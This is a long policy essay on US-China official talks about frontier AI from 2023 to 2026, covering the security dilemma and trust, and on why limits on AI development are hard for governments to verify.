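# Why diplomacy on frontier AI is hard to sustain, and the case for starting with technical working groups

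## Official talks on AI between the United States and China, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have the world's largest AI companies, and since 2023 their governments have met a handful of times to discuss the dangers of the technology these companies are building. The talks chiefly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and their development. Both countries signed a multilateral declaration at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and their officials held bilateral talks in Geneva in May 2024. The talks lapsed after the US administration changed in January 2025 and resumed in 2026 in connection with three meetings between President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a line for warning each other of serious incidents. They had not published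 a definition of an incident, named the offices that would answer the line, or accepted any limit on what either country may build.

### Declarations, working groups and treaties

The form of an understanding about AI largely determines how much it binds the governments involved. A high-level declaration is a statement of principle by leaders or ministers, usually without rules for carrying it out or checking it. A treaty binds its parties under international law. Arms control treaties normally specify what each party must do or give up, and often how the others can verify that it has done so. A working group is a standing body that meets regularly on a narrow set of problems and involves no promise about conduct. The members of a technical working group are specialists from both governments, sometimes joined by outside experts.

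Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Any agreement that limits capabilities needs extensive verification, because a party that complies while the other cheats ends up worse off than before. Diplomats who cannot reach such an agreement often settle for confidence-building measures. These are modest steps, such as a warning channel or advance notice of a test, that make intentions clearer without limiting capabilities.

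Diplomats also sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments. Track 2 talks are unofficial talks between experts, who can explore ideas without committing anyone. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outside experts. This section covers only Track 1 meetings, but a good deal of unofficial contact has taken place alongside them, and it continued after the official talks stopped.

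### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted. They accepted that frontier models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm through deliberate misuse or loss of control, and they agreed to identify the risks together and to meet again. The declaration was high-level. It did not define when a model becomes dangerous, or oblige signatories to test models or report the results. It was useful for later talks because Washington and Beijing had endorsed the same description of the problem.

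Two weeks later President Joe Biden and Xi met in California during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and agreed to open talks between their governments. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), this was the first intergovernmental meeting on AI between the two countries, and it produced no decisions, deliverables or joint statement, though both governments expressed satisfaction at having exchanged views. American officials presented the talks as part of "managing competition" responsibly, in line with the Biden administration's search for guardrails against military conflict. The Chinese delegation pressed the United States to reverse its tightening limits on technology exports and proposed joint research and development. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce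 urgent AI risks* notes that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials.

The China-US Focus analysis, written a month after Geneva, called a formal treaty unlikely any time soon and predicted that parallel unilateral statements would run into problems of verification and enforcement. It questioned the value of a hotline for AI incidents, given how earlier crisis lines between the two countries had worked, and said the most productive exchanges on military AI would probably remain in Track 2. Two and a half years later, there is still no treaty, and the statements have come in parallel. The two governments have since agreed to only one of these measures, the incident hotline.

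The Biden-era talks produced one substantive commitment. At their last meeting, held around the APEC summit in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own published accounts of the meeting, which makes it harder for either to disown. The pledge covered only that decision, not the systems that inform it, such as early warning and intelligence analysis, where AI might shape what a leader believes is happening. Neither government explained what counts as human control or offered the other a way to check it.

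### The lapse and the return to talks in 2026

The United States and China held no second round of the Geneva dialogue before Biden left office in January 2025, and the new administration did not continue it. An account from Fudan University in Shanghai traces the official dialogue from the leaders' agreement in November 2023 through Geneva to the break after Trump's return. The gap between official rounds was 28 months, during which the models that officials had discussed in Geneva went through several generations.

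Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, told reporters in answer to a question that the two leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo gave no date, agenda or level of representation. He described the two countries as leading AI powers that needed to work together on governance. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and the main American voice on the talks ever since, described a less equal relationship. He told CNBC that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the effort and then take them to the world, as reported in The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He added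 that he did not think there would be any discussions if China were ahead.

The two sides first met four months later, on Sunday 20 September, when Bessent and the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, held talks in New York days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). They did not discuss chip export controls, China's main grievance in Geneva, and by the following day Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

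Much of the press overlooked the Geneva talks and called the New York meeting the first AI dialogue between the two countries. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, for example, wrote that they had held "their first dialogue on AI". The error seems to come from dropping a qualifier. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", in the wording of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That description is accurate, as is the one in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which in July had called the planned meeting the first under the Trump administration.

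The Geneva meeting was only about AI, while in New York AI was one item in the eighth round of a trade negotiation that also covered tariff cuts and the extension of a trade truce.

### The Washington summit and its two texts

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September, and the American signals that week were hard to reconcile. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that "super intelligence", his new name for AI, would be a big topic with Xi, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", which he said was also China's position. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). A few hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi spoke of a responsibility to ensure that AI always develops under human control, as Roytburg reported. The next night the White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel.

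The two governments published separate texts on AI rather than a joint statement. The White House released a fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council released its own version on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on the site ChinaTechNews, quotes the relevant passages of both. The passages are similar enough to suggest that officials negotiated a common draft, which each government then adjusted separately.

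| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
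| Warning line | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The more visible difference is in the name. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use the term. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, and no government has announced that it has one. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so the mismatch may be harmless, but it could cause trouble in a dispute over the scope of the talks. An American official could argue that the channel exists only for the most advanced models, and a Chinese official could point to a text that covers AI of any kind.

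The prepositions matter less, though they set different deadlines. A meeting in October would have satisfied only the American text. One in the last week of November would have satisfied the Chinese text but, on a strict reading, been too late for the American one.

Both texts leave out more important details. Bessent's proposal in New York concerned incidents that threaten national security, but five days later both governments wrote only of "incidents". Berkowitz observed that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Neither passage limits what either country may build or deploy, so the channel is a confidence-building measure. When the leaders parted, the two governments only intended to create it.

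The military side of the summit was a little more concrete. The two governments agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, and the one-page Chinese statement announcing it gave few details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level engagement suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

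### Shenzhen and the missing November round

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the APEC summit, would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported the speech, including his warning against "illusions about the differences" between the countries. Bessent was giving his own expectation about testing, and China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing or human judgment as areas of work, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

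Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Accounts of what they agreed on AI vary widely by source. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed on a human role in military decisions, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him describing the commitment in more than one way. He said in one sentence that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved.

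These promises differ greatly in scope. A rule about any military decision would cover a drone choosing a target or a program assigning air defences. A rule about launching major operations would cover neither, and presumably describes what commanders in both countries already do. Either version goes beyond Lima, which concerned only nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. Whether anyone could check it is an even harder question.

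The Chinese account does not confirm Bessent's claim. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xi had used almost the same words in Washington in September. The report attributes them to Xi alone, not to both leaders, and does not mention military decisions. It does report that the two sides agreed to map out an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Bessent may still be right, since leaders often agree in conversation to things that one side prefers not to publish. But the evidence for a pledge at Shenzhen comes from American officials, whereas both governments published the pledge made at Lima.

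A second reported outcome has weaker support. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and the phrase appears neither in Xinhua's account nor in the Reuters report of Bessent's interview that AsiaOne carried. The reported agreement is also hard to reconcile with Trump's stated reluctance in September to add any guardrails. It is best treated as unconfirmed until a government publishes the term and explains what it covers. BigGo Finance also reported that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not gone into a specific definition, which fits the pattern of the September texts. The two sides were also still described as using different terms after the meeting. In Xinhua's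 report, as Xiong (2026) edited it for Guangming Online under the same headline, Xi talks about AI and Trump asks for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

On 17 November, two days before the leaders met, the two governments had still not announced a separate date for the exchange they had promised for that month, according to EconoTimes. No separate round seems to have been reported by early December. Officials may have met without saying so, or the governments may have decided that the leaders' hour in Shenzhen would count. Either way, the public has no agenda, list of participants or result from a second session of the dialogue. The governments have also agreed to establish the incident channel, but they have not said who would staff it, what would trigger a warning or what the recipient should do next.

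Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. In a report carried by AsiaOne, Reuters listed the unfinished business for that meeting as import duty cuts and the fate of the tariff truce, which Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, dates to 10 January 2027. AI is not on the list, though the leaders may well return to it, as they have at each of their three meetings this year. For now, much depends on the two men themselves. Trump seems content with that, having told Xi in Shenzhen that "as long as you and I are in charge ..."

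### The wider forums

The bilateral talks are one of several diplomatic tracks on AI, and the two governments disagree about which should lead. Asked in September whether the new dialogue could serve as a framework for governing AI worldwide, Guo said China wanted the United Nations as "the main channel" and would also keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026 for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, after its own scientific panel had produced a first report, as described in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The summits that began at Bletchley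 continued in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025, where China signed the closing statement and the United States did not. A separate series of summits covers Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed the call to action at the first, in The Hague in 2023, but declined to endorse the more detailed blueprint that the United States and some sixty other countries backed in Seoul the next year. China has also not joined an American-drafted political declaration on military AI that more than 50 governments support. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. The organization offers developing countries a share in the technology, and Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments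 of denial of technology".

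## Why each side distrusts the other's safety proposals

Chinese commentators often direct Pakistan's complaint at the United States, arguing that a country with a lead in AI can use safety rules to keep it. Many people in Washington suspect that Beijing uses safety talks to gain time for its companies to catch up. Either suspicion could be mistaken and still prevent an agreement, because each government has to act before it can know what the other intends.

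### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that it arises because many of the steps a state takes to protect itself leave other states less safe. In one of his examples, Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be a weapon aimed at Britain.

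A powerful AI model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a country repair its own networks or break into a rival's. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), Chinese officials worry that the United States could use Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, against their country. They also ask why Anthropic denies China access to such models for normal purposes. Anthropic says it blocks Chinese-controlled companies to protect US national security.

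Jervis added that leaders cannot bind their successors, so even if one side has good reason to trust the other's intentions, those intentions may not last. China saw this recently when the dialogue it began with Biden's officials in Geneva did not continue after they left office.

### How much trust an agreement needs

In his 2005 book, which Wheeler (2008) quotes, the political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own cooperation, and mistrust as the belief that it would rather exploit. A government can trust another in this sense without liking or approving of it. Trust comes in degrees, so one can write it as a probability.

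A simple game shows how much trust an agreement requires. Two governments each choose whether to hold back on developing dangerous AI or race ahead. The table gives the payoff to the government choosing the row.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gives a state with benign intentions a payoff of 3 if both sides show restraint, 2 if it races while the other shows restraint, 1 if both race, and 0 if it shows restraint while the other races. If *p* is the chance that the other government shows restraint, then restraint yields 3*p* on average and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if *p* is greater than 1/2.

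If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 2.9, the government still prefers mutual restraint, so by Kydd's definition it still deserves trust. But its expected payoff from racing is now 1 + 1.9*p*, where *p* is the probability that the other side complies, so restraint is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds about 0.91. A government that sincerely wants a deal would therefore refuse one with a partner it thought 85 percent likely to comply.

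If the payoff for racing alone is above 3, trust is not enough. At 3.5, for example, a government does better by racing even when it is certain that the other will restrain. An agreement can then work only if checks and penalties change the payoffs. Suppose a government that cheats has a one-in-two chance of getting caught, and loses 2 points if it is. The expected payoff for racing alone falls from 3.5 to 2.5, and restraint becomes worthwhile once *p* exceeds 2/3, so an agreement is possible but still requires a good deal of trust.

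Wheeler, drawing on the philosopher Martin Hollis, sees a weakness in Kydd's whole approach. Trust in the ordinary sense requires people who will sometimes pass up a profitable chance to exploit someone, which a purely self-interested player can never do. The criticism is strong when applied to friendships or alliances. But rivals negotiating with each other can hardly count on such restraint, so Kydd's narrower definition describes their position better.

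Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. In the game, a side is exploited when it restrains alone. If the payoff for that falls from 0 to −4, the threshold in the original game rises from 1/2 to 5/6, even though the gain from exploiting the other side has not changed. Jervis recalled that advocates of a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb thought catastrophe almost certain if the Soviet Union built one first, while opponents thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to wait. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on the competition with China, takes a position close to that of the bomb's advocates. It argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations, and that time to set the terms of the competition is limited. Anyone who believes this will demand a great deal of assurance before agreeing to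 hold back.

A government that prefers mutual restraint may still race because it does not trust the other side. If Washington thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Beijing prefers restraint, but only a 50 percent chance that a Beijing with that preference would trust Washington enough to act on it, then *p*, the probability that Beijing will show restraint, is 40 percent, and Washington races too.

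### Chinese objections: safety as containment

On 30 August 2026, three weeks before Bessent met He Lifeng in New York, the social media account Yuyuan Tantian (2026) published an attack on Anthropic that also set terms for the coming talks. The account is affiliated with the state broadcaster, China Central Television, and Bloomberg describes it as a frequent outlet for official policy thinking. The first condition was a clear distinction between "genuine security threats" and "mere technological competition", which all parties would draw jointly. The second was that the United States "must first prove that the rules are equally effective against its own companies", as translated in Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The account argued that the United States should investigate its own firms and subject them to outside audits before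 asking China to restrict models or disclose risks.

Yuyuan Tantian described the American idea of "control" as "an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies". This view explains why Chinese critics target Anthropic, which warns about the dangers of AI more insistently than most of its competitors and also campaigns to keep China behind. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf, said that the Chinese Communist Party does not seek coexistence in AI, and called access to advanced chips the most significant factor within American control. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) complains that a technology company has taken on the role of advising Washington on how to contain China's AI sector. An analysis from Fudan University adds a commercial motive, noting that Anthropic called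 for an industry-wide slowdown while hurrying toward a stock market listing.

Someone who sincerely fears AI could also want democracies to build it first, so holding both views does not show that the safety concern is a pretext. But Chinese officials cannot tell from Anthropic's statements whether the concern is sincere. The broader Chinese suspicion also predates Anthropic. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, argues in an article from East View Press that Washington treats leadership in AI as central to its global position and revives the "China threat" to protect it.

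Cai Cuihong of Fudan University states the objection in a way that leaves more room for negotiation. As quoted in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, she supports exchanges on incident reports and model evaluation methods, but says China will not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warns against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as security matters.

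Both governments have since made it harder to separate security from competition. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that the United States has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds. It also reports that China's national vulnerability database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's model Claude, after which the Chinese technology company Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude. Around the start of November, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from their systems, although Microsoft had already offered a DeepSeek model to its customers (People's Daily, *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, 2026). Each of these measures may address a real security concern, but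 each also helps a domestic company.

### American objections: weak compliance and delay

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who has researched AI talks at the think tank GovAI, describes the case American sceptics make but does not accept their conclusion. They point first to slow and inadequate enforcement of earlier Chinese commitments on trade and cybersecurity. In 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed that neither government would knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on "intent" and neither side trusted the other to judge it.

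The sceptics also argue that long negotiations suit Beijing. While talks continue, the United States may delay measures it would otherwise take, and China can present itself as a responsible power without giving up much. Kimmel concedes this but says that either government may want to talk and do nothing. Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a related criticism of her own side. She notes that China calls for substantive technical engagement but had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue.

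Kimmel also polled seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation was valuable. But the former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two of twelve topics, while the people involved in unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly all of them. The sample was small and drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the split suggests that American doubt comes more from experience of negotiating with Beijing than from indifference to the risks.

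### The distillation dispute

The most heated American complaint is about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another and can copy some of the original's abilities. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to gain access to Claude. Alibaba had not responded when Bloomberg reported the accusation in August. The dispute moved to government level after July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones and is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify it. White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. The Next Web reports that Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against developers who had stolen intellectual property, and that China's commerce ministry threatened "all necessary measures" in reply.

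Chinese commentators saw the accusation as a political attack presented as a security concern. A common phrase was "the thief crying thief", according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*. They argued that Anthropic had trained its own models on internet data collected without permission. This is a fair charge of inconsistency, but it does not address whether the copying took place.

Even if American companies are right that Chinese companies copy their models' capabilities, this is weak evidence that Beijing would break an agreement on models that help people build weapons. It would show only that Chinese companies want those capabilities and that Beijing has not stopped them from taking them. Those who make the accusation seldom mention that if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying, they would gain less from racing ahead during an American pause, because they would have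 less to copy.

### The same words, different meanings

Both governments say they want safe AI under human control. But the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns Western readers not to assume that the two countries have the same worries just because they use the same terms. In Chinese standards, AI safety also includes control over information.

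Chinese and American concerns still overlap. Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses catastrophic risks in more depth than before, including the danger of terrorists using models to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework calls this danger a "loss of control" over weapons knowledge. American specialists would normally call it misuse, because the model is doing what its user asks. They reserve "loss of control" for a system that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop.

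Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) acknowledges that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of the term. Li Qiang, the legal scholar who wrote it, proposes that the term mean that a system fails to operate in line with the objectives humans intended, or that humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Most American researchers could accept that definition. But the same entry also lists the framework's weapons-knowledge sense, and it quotes a passage that applies "controllability" to the content a model generates, alongside legal compliance.

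"Controllable" has a further meaning in Chinese policy. Kimmel notes that Xi's call in July for "secure and controllable" AI could refer to protecting users, or to protecting China's technology industry and national security against foreign threats. An American official might sign a text calling for controllable AI with a shutdown mechanism in mind, and a Chinese counterpart could then cite the same text to justify censoring a chatbot or replacing foreign software.

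The September incident channel could have the same problem. If a criminal used a downloaded model to plan a chemical attack, a Chinese official might report a loss of control, while an American official might see an ordinary police matter and send no warning. Chinese officials could then take the silence as bad faith. Li suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. "Overall control" means organising, coordinating or planning the group's military actions as well as supporting it, and "effective control" requires direct orders for the particular act. Lawyers in both countries already know these tests, which helps. But the worry about AI is that a system will stop following orders, and the tests were made for people who follow a state's orders.

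### Whether self-interest can replace trust

Some advocates of a deal think the distrust matters less than this suggests. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in September that an agreement between Trump and Xi would be "like a one-page document", as reported in ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argues that the two sides can hold serious talks without trusting each other, as long as both understand how severe the risks are. It says Beijing has a self-interested reason to care, because an AI system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. In China, Tsinghua CISS similarly proposes that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as technological competitors.

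The game supports part of this argument. Suppose that if either government races, both face a risk of disaster that lowers each one's expected payoff by 1 point. Mutual restraint still gives each government 3 points. The level of trust required in the original game then drops from 1/2 to 1/3. In the version where racing alone gave 3.5 points and no level of trust was enough, the required level is now 2/3, so fear of a shared disaster can make an agreement possible where it wasn't before.

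Understanding the danger lowers the level of trust a government needs before it will restrain itself, but not to zero. If the other government is going to race anyway, a government that restrains itself still faces the danger and also falls behind. Bessent made this argument on 8 September when he ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". He could accept all the safety researchers' warnings and still reach that conclusion, because it depends on what he expects Beijing to do. Each government also has to believe that the other understands the danger, and that belief is trust in Kydd's sense.

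Self-interest is enough to motivate a safety measure that is worth taking even if the other side does nothing. The Center for American Progress gives the example of American laboratories publishing their research on keeping models under control. Even if Chinese laboratories did not publish theirs, the United States might benefit, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their own models safer. Measures to keep weapons knowledge from terrorists are probably also worth taking alone. But a country that limits how capable its models may become gives up an advantage if the other side does not do the same, so it needs some reason to expect the other side to comply, as well as an understanding of the risks.

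### Signals that could change beliefs

A government can give its rival a reason to trust it by doing something that a government bent on exploitation would be unlikely to do. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, calls such steps costly signals and finds that they can reassure a rival if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. Speeches are seldom costly signals. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American AI safety institute, quotes Xi's call in July for measures "to forestall loss of control", but a leader who planned to race could have said the same.

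Suppose Washington thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Beijing prefers mutual restraint. Beijing then takes a step that a government with that preference would take 80 percent of the time, and an exploitative one 20 percent. By Bayes' rule, Washington's estimate should rise to about 73 percent (0.32 divided by 0.44). If Washington also expects Beijing to act on its preference, that is enough to justify restraint in the original game, where the threshold is 50 percent, but well below the 91 percent needed when the payoff from racing alone is 2.9. If both kinds of government were equally likely to take the step, the estimate would stay at 40 percent.

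The size of the first step also matters. In Kydd's model, as Yoder and Haynes explain it, two states meet twice and can use the first meeting to signal before the second. If the first step is too small, an exploitative state will take it too, so that it can cheat later when more is at stake. Even a benign state will not risk a step that is too large. Kydd proved that there is always a range of sizes in between at which only benign states cooperate, however little the two trust each other at the start.

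Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model with volunteers in a laboratory. Steps of intermediate size worked best, as Kydd predicted. But the players cooperated much less often than the model implies, and they remained quite uncertain about each other even after the most credible signals. Low initial trust also made cooperation substantially harder, contrary to the theory. Volunteers playing for small sums are at best a rough guide to how governments behave, but the result is discouraging for two governments that begin with so little trust.

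Washington's treatment of its own companies in 2026 is the best American candidate for such a signal. The government applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress describes the result as a secret licensing system that is stricter on American models than on Chinese open-weight ones, and argues that it already meets much of Yuyuan Tantian's second condition. A government that cared only about outrunning China would have had less reason to hold back its leading developers. But Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) notes that the June order required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access. To Beijing, that can look like an attempt to keep a powerful tool for the United States. Publishing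 the licensing rules would make the signal clearer, because Chinese officials could then see whether the rules restrict dangerous models at home as well as abroad.

China could most convincingly show that it takes AI safety seriously by withholding an open-weight model because of its dangerous abilities. That would be a real sacrifice, since open-weight models are central to its effort to spread Chinese AI around the world. So far China has only hinted at this step, and some experts read Xi's July speech as a sign that Beijing might restrict such releases if security problems arose. China has already taken a smaller step. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* describes a new working group on technical standards for AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab. But writing standards requires little sacrifice until one of them stops a Chinese company from releasing a model.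 Even then, Beijing would need to publish the test results behind the decision to show that safety was the reason, since companies also keep models closed to charge for them.

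## Why promises about AI are hard to check

If Beijing withheld a dangerous model and published the test results, American officials would still have to decide whether the results were genuine and whether a second, untested model existed. Almost any promise about frontier AI raises this problem. Governments can sometimes check a promise from outside, as they did with missiles, but more often they would need access to buildings, chips or software that the other side has good reasons to protect.

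### What an inspector would need to see

An agreement on AI could cover several things, each of which leaves different evidence. The table shows what a foreign government could learn about each without the other side's help. A model's weights are the parameters set during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

| | Visible from outside | Hidden from outside |
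|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Large buildings and their power supply; some chip sales | Exact numbers and types of chips; small or disguised sites |
| Training runs | Sites large enough to host one | Whether the chips are training a model, running one or doing other work |
| Model weights | Weights that a developer publishes | Private copies and who holds them |
| Capabilities | Abilities that a developer demonstrates or sells | Abilities that it keeps to itself |
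| Deployment | Public products and weapons in the field | Use inside companies, spy agencies and armed forces |
| Research progress | Papers, hiring and released models | Unpublished methods, including ones that get more from the same chips |

Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch because they are physical and expensive and depend on a narrow supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that a satellite photograph shows only roughly how big a data centre is. The same chips can also do many kinds of work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing power on weather simulations.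 The claim would look suspicious, but it would not prove that the company had trained a banned model. Developers are also getting better at spreading one model's training over many smaller sites, so there may be no single large data centre to find.

Model weights are harder to track. Even a very large model fits on a few hard drives, so a government that promised to delete a model would struggle to show that nobody had kept a copy.

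A country can prove that its model has a capability by demonstrating it, but it has no comparably simple way to prove that none of its models has that capability, or that it has no secret laboratory or research team. As a partial remedy, Harack and colleagues suggest accounting for as much of the country's computing power as possible. If inspectors know what 90 percent of the chips are doing, a hidden project can use only the other 10 percent, plus any chips the country has made in secret.

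Research progress makes even this kind of accounting less useful. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, Daley (2026) notes that better algorithms could let a developer stay under an agreed limit on computing power and still build a model the limit was meant to prevent. Reasoning models can also gain abilities without a new training run, by using more computing power when they answer questions.

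### The comparison with missile silos

Missile silos are large, fixed and built for one purpose, so when the United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles in silos, each could check the other's compliance by counting them in satellite photographs. The two countries failed to agree on a freeze of their strategic weapons in 1964 but reached agreement in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which ended in 1972, largely because satellites had improved in between. Until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, every agreement limiting nuclear weapons relied on this kind of monitoring from outside.

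Counting data centres would not show whether a country was keeping an AI agreement, because the agreement would limit what happens inside them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that on-site inspections would not help much either. An inspector can tell what a computer is doing only by examining the code running on it, and a determined cheat could disguise the code. The article concludes that any limit on military uses of AI would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about data centres, where they think governments could verify rules on large-scale training and use within a few years with serious investment in the necessary hardware. For AI in weapons, though, they expect verification to remain limited even after five years of effort.

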